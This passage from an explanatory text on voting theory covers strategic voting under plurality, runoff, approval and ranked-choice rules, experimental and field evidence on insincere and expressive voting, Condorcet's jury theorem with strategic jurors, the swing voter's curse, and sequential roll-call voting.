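In ranked-choice voting, also called instant runoff, voters rank the candidates on a single ballot. If nobody has a majority of first places, the candidate with the fewest is eliminated, and each ballot for that candidate then counts for the next one ranked on it. This repeats until someone has a majority.

With three candidates, a voter can safely rank a hopeless favourite first, because the vote moves to the second choice as soon as the favourite is eliminated. Ranking a favourite first can backfire if that candidate is strong enough to outlast the second choice but too weak to win, as a is in the 21-voter election. With sincere rankings, a has eight first places, b has seven and c has six. The Condorcet winner, c, is eliminated, and b then beats a by 13 to 8.

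Seven of a's supporters prefer c to b. If two of them rank c first, a has six first places, b has seven and c has eight. Then a is eliminated, and c beats b by 13 to 8. This is an equilibrium, since nobody can get a better result by changing only their own ballot.

Under ranked-choice voting, as under plurality, Nash equilibrium alone rules out very little, because it is an equilibrium for all voters to rank the same candidate first, whoever that candidate is. Durand and colleagues leave ranked-choice voting out of their comparison but doubt that it is good at electing Condorcet winners. They cite experiments by Karine Van der Straeten and colleagues in which voters tended to rank candidates truthfully because the system was too complex to manipulate.

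## Do real voters behave as these models predict?

The models predict that voters will abandon candidates who can't win, and that ballots will settle into an equilibrium, although the theory often can't determine which one. Testing either prediction requires knowing what voters want, which a strategic ballot doesn't reveal. Experimenters can set participants' preferences by paying them according to who wins. In real elections, researchers have to infer preferences from surveys, from votes under a different rule, or from how similar people vote elsewhere.

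### A divided majority in the laboratory

Forsythe, Rietz and colleagues (1996), in *An Experimental Study of Voting Rules and Polls in Three-Candidate Elections*, tested Myerson and Weber's theory of voting equilibria on groups of 14 students. (Myerson and Weber were both on the team.) What each student earned depended on their type and on the winner:

| Number of voters | If Orange wins | If Green wins | If Blue wins |
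|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $1.60 | $1.20 | $0.30 |
| 4 | $1.20 | $1.60 | $0.30 |
| 6 | $0.60 | $0.60 | $1.90 |

Everyone knew the whole table. Blue is the Condorcet loser, since eight of the 14 voters prefer either opponent to Blue, but if everyone votes sincerely under plurality, Blue wins 6-4-4. Sincere voting is an equilibrium here, as in Myerson and Weber's example of a divided majority. In each of the other two equilibria, all eight majority voters support the same candidate, who wins 8-6.

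The experiment consisted of 288 elections held under plurality, approval voting or the Borda rule. Under each rule, six groups held eight elections each without polls, and another six held eight each with a non-binding poll before every election.

Under plurality, most groups found one of the two-candidate equilibria. The third-place candidate averaged only 10% of the vote, compared with 26–30% under the other rules, where the theory allows or requires a close three-way race. Groups needed some practice, as 11 of the 14 plurality elections that did not fit a two-candidate equilibrium came in the first half of a group's series.

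Polls helped the majority choose between its two candidates, Orange and Green. One led the other in 44 of the 48 plurality polls, and the one ahead won or tied for first in 41 of those 44 elections. Orange and Green tied in the other four polls, and Blue then won three of those elections and tied for first in the fourth.

Blue won this often, counting ties as fractions of a win:

| Rule | Without polls | With polls |
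|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 26% | 20% |
| Approval | 19% | 15% |
| Borda | 10% | 11% |

With so few sessions, the effect of polls in this table is not statistically significant, and the difference between plurality and the other rules is borderline. But Forsythe, Myerson and colleagues (1993), in *An Experiment on Coordination in Multi-Candidate Elections*, had already found that polls significantly reduce the Condorcet loser's chances under plurality. In that experiment, the majority candidate listed first on the ballot usually won. Ballot order doesn't affect anyone's payoffs, but all voters can see it, so they can use it to coordinate on one majority candidate when the theory doesn't predict which.

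Almost all of the majority voters' plurality ballots in the 1996 experiment were consistent with some equilibrium, but this is a weak test because any vote for Orange or Green passes it. The share of these ballots that went to the voter's second choice is more informative. It was 37%, compared with 0% under sincere voting and 50% under perfect coordination, which would require four of the eight majority voters to give up their favourite.

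In two of the groups that used plurality voting with polls, the majority alternated between electing Orange and Green. Each result is an equilibrium of a single election, but alternating makes sense only for people who expect to vote together again.

The models of repeated polls described earlier assume that people answer honestly. Participants mostly did so under plurality, where majority voters needed the information to coordinate. Under the Borda rule, more than half of the majority voters' poll responses were blank or were ballots that would have been dominated in the election. If Blue polled well, a majority voter could hope that other majority voters would support that voter's preferred candidate to stop Blue. The others seem to have recognized this tactic, since Blue led nine of the Borda polls but won or tied only one of the elections that followed.

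Members of a majority may also disagree about which of their candidates is better because they have different evidence. In an experiment by Bouton, Castanheira and Llorente-Saguer, majority voters under plurality could pool their evidence only by splitting their votes, which made it harder to defeat the minority's candidate. Some groups split their votes and others coordinated on one candidate, depending on the size of the minority. Majority voters did much better under approval voting, because they could vote for both of their candidates.

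### Which rules can people handle?

Voting strategically is fairly easy with three candidates and two obvious camps. In *Strategic, Sincere and Heuristic Voting under Four Election Rules*, Blais, Laslier and colleagues (2009) gave 734 participants in France and Canada a harder problem. Five candidates stood at positions 1, 6, 10, 14 and 19 on a line from 0 to 20. Voters were in groups of 21 or 63, with positions spread evenly along the line, and each received 20 euros or Canadian dollars minus their distance from the winner. Each group voted four times in a row under the same rule and saw the results after each election.

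The candidate in the centre, at 10, is the Condorcet winner. The table shows how often that candidate won and which simple description best fitted the ballots:

| Rule | Wins for the Condorcet winner | How people voted |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 49% | For their favourite among the top two |
| Two-round runoff | 54% | For their favourite among the top three |
| Approval | 79% | By the leader rule |
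| Ranked-choice | 0% | Sincerely |

Under plurality, sincere voting correctly predicted 69% of votes in the first election but only 45% in the fourth, when the top-two description correctly predicted 80%. Under approval voting, Laslier's leader rule correctly predicted about 87% of decisions to approve or reject a candidate. Blais and colleagues suspect, however, that other simple rules based on candidates' chances would do about as well.

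In the first round of a runoff, people abandoned hopeless candidates but did not otherwise vote strategically. A voter at position 7, for example, would get 19 euros if the candidate at 6 won, 17 if the centrist won and 13 if the candidate at 14 won. The centrist would win any second round they reached, while a second round between the other two would be an even contest, worth 16 euros to this voter on average. This voter should therefore help the centrist reach the second round, but 80% of voters in this position or its mirror image voted for their favourite.

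Blais and colleagues conclude that people vote strategically when the reasoning is simple, and otherwise use a rule of thumb or vote sincerely. Complexity may not fully explain this, since the voter in this example would gain only one euro on average even if their vote were decisive. People who abandon an extreme candidate under plurality often have more to gain.

Under ranked-choice voting, where strategy is hardest to work out, voters ranked about nine in ten pairs of candidates honestly. These honest rankings always eliminated the centrist, because the candidates on either side of the centrist picked up votes from the extreme candidates.

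Voters in real ranked-choice elections may have little need for elaborate strategies. *Simpler Than You Think* (2026) analyses 110 elections: 54 New York City primaries from 2021, 52 Alaskan elections from 2024 and four multi-winner council elections in Portland. It computes the fewest extra ballots that losing candidates would have needed to win. When a candidate needed less than 20% more ballots, the method requiring the fewest was always to add ballots that ranked the candidate first. In theory, an indirect method could require fewer, such as adding ballots for a weak candidate who would then eliminate a strong one.

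In New York's Democratic mayoral primary, Eric Adams beat Kathryn Garcia in the final round by 404,513 votes to 397,316, so 7,198 more ballots ranking Garcia first would have elected her.

These calculations concern added ballots, whereas a strategic voter changes a ballot they would have cast anyway. In the 21-voter election, two of a's supporters could elect c by moving c to first place, and a study of added ballots would not test for this. The ballots also don't show whether people ranked the candidates honestly.

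Gemp, Lanctot and colleagues (2026) had data on what voters wanted in *Nash without Numbers*. The data came from an online experiment in which each of 115 four-person groups chose a leader, whose score on a later quiz determined the group's pay. After a discussion, participants rated their own willingness to lead from 0 to 10 and ranked the other three. The other two members then decided a runoff between the two most willing. Participants also reported privately whom they wanted to win.

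This rule creates unusual strategies. For example, someone who wants to lead but has no support can do better by claiming to be unwilling, which lets a more popular member into the runoff. Since participants had given rankings rather than utilities, Gemp and colleagues also needed a way to compare uncertain results. They treated each way chance could affect the election as a ballot ranking the participant's possible actions, then used a voting rule to find the best action.

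By this standard, about 30% of the groups were in equilibrium. In the rest, at least one member could have done better. The group rate understates how well individuals did, because a group passes only if all four members choose well. If each member had the same independent chance of choosing well, a 30% success rate for groups would mean that about 74% of individuals did so. Participants also had to guess what the others would do, and a reasonable guess can turn out to be wrong.

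### Do voters desert third candidates in real elections?

Brazilian cities with more than 200,000 registered voters elect their mayors by runoff, while smaller ones use plurality. Fujiwara (2011), in *A Regression Discontinuity Test of Strategic Voting and Duverger's Law*, compared cities just above and just below that threshold, which should be similar apart from the voting rule. Plurality caused voters to switch from third-placed candidates to the top two, as Duverger's law predicts. The voting rule may also affect who runs, but Fujiwara found that the number of candidates and their parties did not explain the result.

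The effect was stronger in close elections. This is hard to reconcile with Myatt and Fisher's formula, which implies that the third candidate's supporters have more reason to switch when the leader is further ahead. A fixed preference for voting honestly could explain the difference, since it would outweigh the gain from switching unless the vote had a reasonable chance of changing the result.

Past results also seem to help real voters coordinate, as they did in the laboratory. *Expressive Voting and Its Cost* (Pons and Tricaud, 2017) cites a study by Anagol and Fujiwara of candidates who narrowly finished second or third. Those who finished second were substantially more likely than those who finished third to run in the next election and win it. Since the two groups had almost the same support, the ranking itself probably gave voters a focal point.

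However, insincere votes do not always go to the leading candidates. 慶 (2024) compared Japan's 2017 general election with South Korea's in 2016 and found more strategic voting in Japan. Strategic voters in South Korea tended to choose the major parties, but in Japan they moved in no consistent direction. Scattered votes like these do not produce the two-candidate races the theory predicts.

### How many voters are strategic?

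Estimates of strategic voting range from 3% to 85%, largely because some studies measure how many people vote insincerely, while others measure how many would do so if it benefited them. In the earlier example with shares of 30%, 25% and 45%, suppose that every voter is strategic and all of B's supporters vote for A. Only 25% of voters then vote insincerely, because the others already prefer a candidate who can win. If B's supporters were only 3% of the electorate, just 3% would vote insincerely, even though every voter would still be strategic.

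Surveys usually measure insincere votes by comparing people's stated preferences with their reported votes, as Eggers and Vivyan have done for Britain. Pons and Tricaud report that such estimates range from 3%, in a study by Blais, Nadeau and colleagues, to 17%, in one by Niemi and colleagues. The estimates can be too high or too low, because people who falsely claim to have voted for the winner may look strategic, while those who adjust their stated preferences to match their vote look sincere.

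Kawai and Watanabe (2013), in *Inferring Strategic Voting*, estimated from Japanese election results that between 63% and 85% of voters were strategic, but that only 1.4% to 4.2% of those strategic voters voted for someone other than their favourite.

The method compares similar towns in different districts. For example, a liberal, a centrist and a conservative might be running in both a liberal district and a conservative one, each of which contains a liberal town. If everyone votes sincerely, the two towns should vote alike. If many voters are strategic, the town in the conservative district may support the centrist, because the liberal has no chance there. The results are ranges because the model has many equilibria and the data can't identify a single value.

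A small share of insincere votes can still change who wins many seats. In an earlier version of *Inferring Strategic Voting*, Kawai and Watanabe (2010) estimated that between 2.4% and 5.5% of all voters were insincere. Many races were close, so if everyone had voted sincerely, one party would have gained 17 to 40 of the 175 seats they studied, and another would have lost 20 to 45.

German voters cast two votes, one for a party list and one for a local candidate. The list vote is proportional, which gives people a reason to vote for their favourite party, while the local race uses plurality. Pons and Tricaud report that Jörg Spenkuch compared the two votes and estimated that about a third of voters are strategic. In another study, Spenkuch examined an unusual case in which a party could gain seats by getting fewer votes in one district, and found that at least 8% of voters there did not vote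 sincerely.

A third is far below the Japanese estimate. The countries may really differ, but the studies also used different methods. Kawai and Watanabe allow voters in each district to have almost any shared beliefs about who can win, so their model could count differences between districts that have other causes as strategic voting. Spenkuch's comparison has a different weakness. Some people may split their two votes because they like a local candidate personally.

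All the field estimates of insincere voting are well below the 37% of majority ballots that were insincere in the experiment with Orange, Green and Blue. That experiment gave most voters a reason to coordinate and let them practise. Blais and colleagues also suggest that many real voters clearly prefer one candidate and are nearly indifferent between the others, so they have little reason to switch.

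### Expressive voting

People in a laboratory election feel no loyalty to Orange, but real voters may want to support a party whether or not it can win. This is the expressive motive from the turnout models, but here it affects whom people vote for as well as whether they vote. It can explain elections in which many people stay with a hopeless candidate.

French elections offer a good test. If nobody wins in the first round, the top two candidates qualify for a second, and so does any other candidate whose votes exceed 12.5% of registered citizens. The second round is a plurality election. Voters have just seen the first-round results, so they have excellent information about who can win. *Expressive Voting and Its Cost* (Pons and Tricaud, 2018) compares districts where the third candidate barely qualified with those where they barely missed out.

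According to their 2017 draft, a third candidate raises the share of registered citizens who vote for any candidate by 7.2 percentage points and reduces the top two's combined share by 6.0 points. IPP's *Expressive voting and its consequences*, a later summary of the research, reports slightly larger effects of 7.8 and 6.9 points.

The third candidate gets about 13 points, according to the draft's figures. Pons and Tricaud estimate that between 45% and 73% of this support comes from "switchers", who would otherwise have voted for one of the top two. The rest comes from "loyal" voters, who would otherwise have abstained or cast a blank or invalid ballot.

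Switchers mostly take votes from whichever of the top two candidates is ideologically closer to the third. In some elections, the third candidate was to the left or right of both opponents and had little chance of finishing in the top two. In 19.2% of these, the lost votes defeat the candidate who is most switchers' second choice and also the Condorcet winner.

Myatt's theory of partial desertion does not explain this very well, because it predicts that voters who have all seen something as precise as a first-round result will nearly all move to the stronger challenger. In France, the effect on the top two was just as strong when the third candidate was very unlikely to overtake either of them.

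Some voters may back a losing party for strategic reasons, because showing its strength might help it in later elections or push a larger party towards its policies. These voters would cast the same ballots as loyal supporters. The French results are therefore evidence against the theory that voters care only about who wins the current election, but they do not establish that people vote purely to express themselves.

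Pons and Tricaud's own model combines both motives. It has three types of voter:

- Expressive voters always choose their favourite.
- Naive strategic voters follow the rule that would be best for their group if everyone in it were strategic.
- Sophisticated strategic voters also allow for the other two types, and so know that more of them have to switch.

If too few voters are sophisticated, the Condorcet winner loses. Pons and Tricaud find their results consistent with the existence of all three types.

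Loyal voters appear in Brazil too. *Turnout and Invalid Voting in Brazilian Municipal Elections* (2026) uses data from 5,570 municipalities between 2000 and 2020 and finds more abstention and invalid voting under the runoff system than under one-round voting, mainly because the second round offers fewer choices. This fits expressive voting, but also models of costly voting, since someone who sees little difference between the two finalists has little reason to go to the polls.

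Candidates could withdraw to spare their supporters the choice between voting loyally and voting strategically. In France, third candidates who qualify for the second round generally stay in unless their parties have agreed otherwise. Pons and Tricaud infer that these candidates value competing in that round more than influencing who wins it.

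## What should a voter infer from the chance of casting the deciding vote?

In most of the elections discussed so far, voters want different results. Jurors, by contrast, may all want to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, but have different evidence about the defendant's guilt.

Voting is then a way to pool evidence. Whether a juror's vote is pivotal depends on how the others vote, which depends on what those others know. A juror can therefore learn something about the defendant by supposing that their vote will decide the verdict.

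### Condorcet's jury theorem

Condorcet gave a statistical argument for majority rule in 1785. Suppose an odd number of voters choose between two candidates, one of which is better for everyone. Each voter independently has the same probability p of identifying the better one, and votes for the candidate they judge better. If p is more than ½, a majority of three or more voters is more likely to be right than any one of them, and its probability of being right approaches 1 as the group grows.

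For example, if each voter is right with probability p = 70%, all three voters in a group of three are right with probability 0.7³ = 34.3%, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 44.1%. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time. This rises to 92% with 11 voters and to over 99.99% with 101.

The theorem assumes that voters make mistakes independently. If they all form their opinions from the same misleading article, a thousand of them are no more reliable than one. It also assumes that people vote sincerely, meaning that each votes for whichever candidate seems better on their own evidence. *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (Austen-Smith and Banks, 1996) showed that sincere voting need not be a Nash equilibrium, even when everyone wants the same thing.

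### Three jurors

Suppose three jurors think before the trial that the defendant is equally likely to be guilty or innocent. Each then gets a private piece of evidence that points the right way 70% of the time, and they vote without discussing it. They consider convicting an innocent person and acquitting a guilty one equally bad.

Under majority rule, a juror is pivotal only if the other two disagree. If those two vote sincerely, one has evidence of guilt and the other evidence of innocence, and the two pieces of evidence cancel out. The juror's own evidence should then decide their vote, so sincere voting is an equilibrium.

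Now suppose that conviction requires a unanimous vote and that anything else means acquittal. A juror is pivotal only if both of the others vote to convict. If they are voting sincerely, both have evidence of guilt. A juror with evidence of innocence should then compare two probabilities:

- If the defendant is guilty, this combination of evidence has probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.147.
- If the defendant is innocent, it has probability 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.063.

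If the juror's vote decides the verdict, the probability of guilt is 0.147 / (0.147 + 0.063) = 70%, compared with 30% on the juror's own evidence alone. The vote has no effect otherwise, so the juror should vote to convict. Sincere voting is therefore not an equilibrium.

Sincere voting can fail under majority rule too, if evidence is more reliable in one direction. Suppose each juror's evidence points to guilt 60% of the time when the defendant is guilty, and to innocence 90% of the time when the defendant is innocent. A juror with evidence of innocence would put the probability of guilt at 31%. But with two other jurors, this juror's vote matters only if those two split, which is much more likely if the defendant is guilty (48%) than if the defendant is innocent (18%). Given a split, the probability of guilt rises to 54%, so the juror should vote to convict.

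Austen-Smith and Banks found that when voters are equally competent, sincere voting is an equilibrium under the voting rule that makes the best use of their evidence. Under a different rule, voters have a reason to compensate for the rule's bias.

### Unanimity and wrongful convictions

Lawyers usually defend unanimity as a protection for innocent defendants. Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argued in *Convicting the Innocent* (1998) that strategic voting undermines this protection.

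In the example, jurors can't all ignore evidence of innocence in equilibrium. If the other two always vote to convict, the third juror learns nothing from their votes and should rely on their own evidence. In the equilibrium where all jurors use the same strategy and their votes depend on the evidence, jurors with evidence of guilt vote to convict. Those with evidence of innocence sometimes vote to convict, just often enough that a pivotal juror with evidence of innocence puts guilt at exactly 50%.

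For n jurors, let s be the probability that a juror with evidence of innocence votes to convict. A juror then votes to convict a guilty defendant with probability 0.7 + 0.3s and an innocent one with probability 0.3 + 0.7s. The equilibrium condition is

((0.7 + 0.3s) / (0.3 + 0.7s))ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.7 / 0.3.

Solving it for different jury sizes gives:

| Number of jurors | Vote to convict despite evidence of innocence | Innocent defendants convicted | Guilty defendants acquitted |
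|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 31% | 14% | 50% |
| 6 | 65% | 19% | 48% |
| 12 | 82% | 21% | 48% |
| Very many | Nearly 100% | 23% | 47% |

In this example, larger juries convict more innocent people, which Feddersen and Pesendorfer found can happen when conviction requires a unanimous vote. If a 12-person jury needed only seven votes to convict, sincere voting would be an equilibrium, and the jury would convict 4% of innocent defendants and acquit 12% of guilty ones.

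The comparison is less clear if jurors want to convict only when guilt is beyond reasonable doubt, say at least 90% likely. Three jurors can then vote sincerely under unanimity, because a juror with evidence of innocence who knew that the other two had evidence of guilt would put guilt at only 70%. Sincere voting fails with twelve jurors, because such a juror would put guilt at 99.98% if the other 11 had evidence of guilt.

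In the equilibrium with 12 jurors and this higher standard, unanimity convicts 0.5% of innocent defendants but acquits 86% of guilty ones. Requiring eight votes would convict about 1% of the innocent and acquit 28% of the guilty. Unanimity protects the innocent slightly better in this case, but it acquits about three times as many guilty people.

The results also depend on having only two kinds of evidence. Martinelli (1998) lets evidence vary continuously in strength and finds a condition under which unanimity is still biased towards convicting the innocent. In a later version with John Duggan, he shows that as the jury grows, the probability of a mistake goes to zero under every rule that requires a fixed fraction of the votes short of unanimity. Under unanimity, it goes to zero only if jurors can receive arbitrarily strong evidence of innocence. A juror who saw the defendant in another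 city at the time of the crime, for example, can safely ignore what the other votes imply.

### Hung juries and discussion

Unlike the juries in this model, real juries usually talk before they vote, and their split votes often lead to a mistrial instead of an acquittal. Peter Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* adds both features to the model and finds that they can restore sincere voting and make unanimity a good rule again.

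To see how mistrials help, suppose the three jurors in the example must agree on either verdict, and any disagreement leads to a new trial with new jurors and new evidence. If all jurors vote sincerely, a jury agrees on the right verdict with probability 0.343 and on the wrong one with probability 0.027, so the eventual verdict is right 93% of the time. A juror with evidence of innocence who faces two votes to convict can now force a new trial by voting to acquit. This is better than convicting, which would be right 70% of the time. But a jury agrees only 37% of the time, so reaching a verdict takes 2.7 trials on average.

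Discussion is an easier way to improve the verdict. If the jurors share the same standard of proof, they have no reason to lie about their evidence, so they can take a straw poll and then all vote for whichever verdict the combined evidence supports. With three jurors, that verdict is right 78.4% of the time, the same as under majority rule.

Jurors with different standards for conviction may be less honest. Under unanimity, a juror who is quicker to convict than the others might exaggerate the evidence of guilt to win them over. In *Judging the Jury Vote*, Chen (2002) quotes Feddersen as saying that unanimity "doesn't promote discussion as well as some people have thought".

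### Why the best strategy is an equilibrium

Austen-Smith and Banks's result left it unclear whether rational voters would do as well as Condorcet's sincere ones. Andrew McLennan largely settled this in 1998 with a theorem about common-interest games, in which every player gets the same payoff. He proved that if all players use the same strategy, and no other shared strategy would give them a higher payoff, they are in a Nash equilibrium.

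The proof is by contradiction. Suppose one voter could raise the common payoff by switching to another strategy. Now let every voter switch with the same tiny probability. The chance that two or more switch is negligible compared with the chance that exactly one does, and a single switch raises the payoff. Everyone would therefore do better by sharing this slightly altered strategy, so the original was not the best.

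Therefore, whenever sincere voting would make a large group almost certain to choose correctly, some equilibrium does at least as well. Voters may have to vote insincerely to reach that equilibrium, but only in a way that helps the group.

The three jurors under unanimity illustrate both the theorem and its limits. If they vote sincerely, they reach the right verdict 65.8% of the time. The equilibrium in the table, which is their best shared strategy, raises this to 68.0%. They could do better still by using different strategies from one another. If two of them always vote to convict, the third in effect decides alone and is right 70% of the time. This arrangement is also an equilibrium. No equilibrium under unanimity can match the 78.4% they would achieve under majority rule.

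McLennan's theorem also does not establish whether voters will find the good equilibrium. As in other elections, it is also an equilibrium for everyone to vote for the same candidate, whatever the evidence. But later results show that in large groups of known size, under weak conditions, every equilibrium in which voters share a strategy and respond to their evidence almost always selects the better candidate. Ekmekci and Lauermann (2022), in *Information aggregation in Poisson elections*, call this the modern Condorcet jury theorem.

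### The swing voter's curse

Feddersen and Pesendorfer showed in 1996 why voters with no useful evidence may prefer to abstain even when voting takes no time or effort.

Suppose three voters all want the better of two candidates to win. One knows which candidate is better, and the other two think each is equally likely to be. If the two uninformed voters abstain, the informed voter always elects the better candidate. If only one of them abstains, the other votes for the worse candidate half the time. That creates a tie, which is settled by a coin toss, so the group elects the better candidate only 75% of the time.

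The uninformed voter's ballot changes the result only when it goes against the informed voter's, so it can only make the result worse. Feddersen and Pesendorfer called this the swing voter's curse, after the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

Uninformed voters should sometimes vote, though, if others vote without regard to the evidence. Suppose a group has one informed voter, one uninformed voter and a partisan who always votes for A. If the uninformed voter abstains and B is better, the result is a tie. If the uninformed voter votes for B, that vote cancels the partisan's and the informed voter decides. The uninformed voter should therefore vote for B, even if they think A is probably better.

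### Voters with some expertise

Most people know something about an election, but few are certain. *Aggregating Information by Voting* (McMurray 2013) allows each voter's probability q of being right to take any value between 50% and 100%. Each voter knows their own q and how expertise varies in the population. McMurray finds that even in a large electorate, people with only moderate expertise continue to vote rather than defer to the many people who know more.

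A vote for the better candidate matters if that candidate is tied or one vote behind. A vote for the worse candidate matters if the better one is tied or one vote ahead. Since most votes go to the better candidate, being one vote ahead is more likely than being one behind, and this is the source of the curse. But in a large electorate the ratio depends only on how the votes divide, not on how many there are. Someone should vote if

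q / (1 − q) ≥ √(expected votes for the better candidate / expected votes for the worse one).

If expertise is spread evenly between 50% and 100%, the cutoff for voting is 1/√2, or about 71%, so 59% of people vote, including some whose expertise is below the average of 75%. The better candidate gets about 85% of the votes.

Abstention also improves the result, because it stops weak evidence from counting as much as strong evidence. McMurray proves that equilibrium turnout maximises the chance of electing the better candidate. Compulsory voting would therefore lower that chance in this model, and so would discouraging everyone with below-average expertise from voting.

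All these voters share the same goal. In a disputed election, a voter may trust the experts' knowledge but doubt that they want the same result.

### When turnout depends on the truth

The modern jury theorem can fail if the expected number of voters depends on which candidate is better. The state of the economy, for example, could affect both which policy is right and how many people have time to vote. Ekmekci and Lauermann show that there is still an equilibrium that almost always selects the better candidate, but there are also equilibria in which the same candidate wins regardless of who is better.

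A single vote is more likely to decide the outcome when fewer people vote, so a voter who casts the deciding vote should give more weight to the possibility that turnout is low. If turnout is lower when B is the better option, this is a reason to vote for B. This effect has been called a "participation curse".

The square-root formula for ties shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose A gets 10% of the votes if A is better and 5% if B is better. With 1,000 expected voters either way, the probability of a tie is around e⁻⁴⁰⁰ if A is better and e⁻⁵⁶⁴ if B is better. A pivotal voter should conclude that A is better, so people would start switching to A. But if only 500 people are expected to vote when B is better, the second probability rises to around e⁻²⁸². A pivotal voter should then conclude that B is better, and even voters with fairly strong evidence for A have reason to vote for B.

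With unequal turnout, there is always an equilibrium in which the candidate who is better when turnout is low wins almost every time. Voters with the strongest evidence for the other candidate still vote for that candidate, but they are too few to win. Allowing voters to abstain does not remove these equilibria.

The reasoning requires voters to compare extremely small probabilities, as in large Poisson elections between three candidates. It also requires them to know the expected turnout in each case, although any difference in turnout will do if the electorate is large enough.

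Unequal turnout also complicates McLennan's theorem. An earlier version, *Information Aggregation in Poisson-Elections* (2019), finds that the theorem still holds if we maximise the payoff of a typical member of the population, whether or not they vote. It fails if we maximise the total payoff of those who vote, because that total gives more weight to the case in which more people turn out.

### Do people reason this way?

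Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, tested the theory on juries of three and six, using evidence that was right 70% of the time. Under a unanimity rule without discussion, the theory predicts that participants with evidence of innocence will vote to convict 31% of the time in juries of three and 65% in juries of six. The observed rates were 36% and 48%. Participants therefore voted against their own evidence more often in larger juries, but the increase was smaller than predicted.

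The verdicts fitted the theory less well than the individual votes. Juries convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule, although the theory predicts the opposite for juries of six. Small differences in how individuals vote have a large effect on verdicts under unanimity because conviction requires all six votes. If jurors whose evidence points to innocence vote to convict 48% of the time, a jury of six will convict an innocent defendant at most 7% of the time, compared with the predicted 19%. Guarnaschelli and colleagues could explain both the votes and the verdicts with quantal response equilibrium, which also helped to explain turnout in the laboratory.

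Battaglini, Morton and Palfrey (2010), in *The Swing Voter's Curse in the Laboratory*, tested abstention. Participants had to identify which of two jars the experimenters had chosen. Each jar held nine white balls and three coloured ones, red in one jar and yellow in the other. Each participant drew one ball, and only a coloured ball revealed the chosen jar, so each had a 25% chance of being informed.

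Uninformed participants tended to abstain when there were no partisans and to vote against the partisans when there were some. They did not fully offset the partisans' votes, and individuals varied, but turnout, winning margins and the share of correct decisions were close to the predictions.

These participants may not have worked out what a pivotal vote implies, since the familiar rule "leave it to those who know" leads to the same behaviour. In defence of the theory, McMurray similarly argues that voters can ask which kinds of people should vote for the good of the group, and follow their own advice, without thinking about pivotal votes.

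In *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction in the Laboratory* (2014), Ignacio Esponda and Emanuel Vespa designed an experiment in which such rules would not help. Each participant voted with two computers whose programming they knew. The computers could disagree only if one particular answer was correct, so participants should always have voted for that answer, whatever their own evidence suggested.

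Between 50% and 80% of participants failed to do this, depending on how much feedback they received. Hints and further practice did not solve the problem. People did much better when they saw the computers' votes before casting their own, so most could work out what a disagreement meant once it had happened. They struggled to imagine the disagreement beforehand, which simultaneous voting requires.

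## What changes when voters with known preferences vote one after another?

In a roll call, a ballot can change how later voters vote, whereas in a simultaneous election it can change only the count. Early voters can use this to influence later voters or to let them cast the votes needed to elect a candidate, so the same voters with the same preferences may elect a different candidate than they would by voting simultaneously.

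### Working backwards from the last voter

When voters vote one after another, a voter's strategy specifies a ballot for every possible list of earlier ballots. In the elections considered here, all voters know one another's preferences. Xia and Conitzer (2010), in *Stackelberg Voting Games*, named these elections after Heinrich von Stackelberg, an economist who studied markets in which one firm moves first. They are also called roll-call voting games, a name that *The Complexity of Online Manipulation of Sequential Elections* (2013) traces to an earlier paper.

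Nash equilibrium is too permissive when voters vote one after another, as it is in simultaneous voting. Suppose three voters all prefer x to y, but each plans to vote for y whatever the others do. No voter can elect x by changing only their own plan, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But if voter 1 did vote for x, voter 2 would be foolish to stick to the plan, because voting for x too would elect x.

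A subgame-perfect equilibrium excludes such foolish plans. It requires the remaining voters' plans to form a Nash equilibrium from every point in the voting onwards, including points that the earlier voters were not expected to reach.

To find such an equilibrium, we can start with the last voter, who sees all the other ballots and chooses the best available result. The second-to-last voter can predict this choice for each ballot they might cast, so they too can choose between results. The same reasoning works back to the first voter. In the example, voter 3 will elect x if the first two voters disagree, so x wins.

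This method always produces a pure equilibrium, and it produces only one result if no voter is indifferent between two results. The last voter may have several ballots that lead to their best result, but they all lead to the same one. Each earlier voter then compares results that are already determined, and has only one favourite among them. If a lottery breaks ties, each set of tied winners counts as a separate result, so voters must have strict preferences over these sets as well as over single candidates.

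### With two candidates, the majority wins

Desmedt and Elkind again assume lazy voters and ties broken by lot. They find that, with two candidates, each voter forecasts each candidate's total by adding their existing votes to the number of later voters who prefer that candidate. The voter votes for their favourite if the forecast is a tie or puts their favourite one vote behind, and otherwise abstains.

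Suppose five voters vote in the order ABABA, where each letter is a voter's favourite:

| Turn | Favourite | Forecast for A | Forecast for B | Ballot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 2 | 2 | A |
| 2 | B | 3 | 1 | Abstains |
| 3 | A | 2 | 1 | Abstains |
| 4 | B | 2 | 0 | Abstains |
| 5 | A | 1 | 0 | Abstains |

A wins by one vote to none. Voter 2 could cancel out the vote for A but has no reason to, because the other two A-supporters would still have enough votes to win.

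The candidate whom the majority prefers wins in every order, but the order affects how many votes the winner gets. If the three A-supporters vote first, all three have to vote, because if one abstained, the two B-supporters could force a tie. If the B-supporters go first, they abstain, and only the last A-supporter votes.

In general, the losing side never votes, and the winner gets between one vote and one more than the number of people on the losing side. With 60 A-supporters and 40 B-supporters, A could get anywhere from 1 to 41 votes, depending on the order in which people vote. Because the total mostly reflects this order, it would be poor evidence that a politician has a mandate.

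When the same lazy voters vote simultaneously, there is no pure equilibrium if the two sides are unequal. Voting in turn solves this problem because they no longer have to guess who else will vote.

### Do senators think ahead?

The forecasting rule implies that early voters can abstain and rely on later ones to vote. In the order AAAB, for example, the first A-supporter abstains and the other two vote.

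The same logic can apply when people have to vote yes or no. Suppose three senators from one party all want a bill to pass, but each would rather vote against it because it is unpopular at home. The bill needs two of their votes. If they vote simultaneously, any two of them voting yes is an equilibrium, and so is all three voting no. If they vote in turn, the only outcome is that the first senator votes no, knowing that the other two will then have to vote yes to pass the bill.

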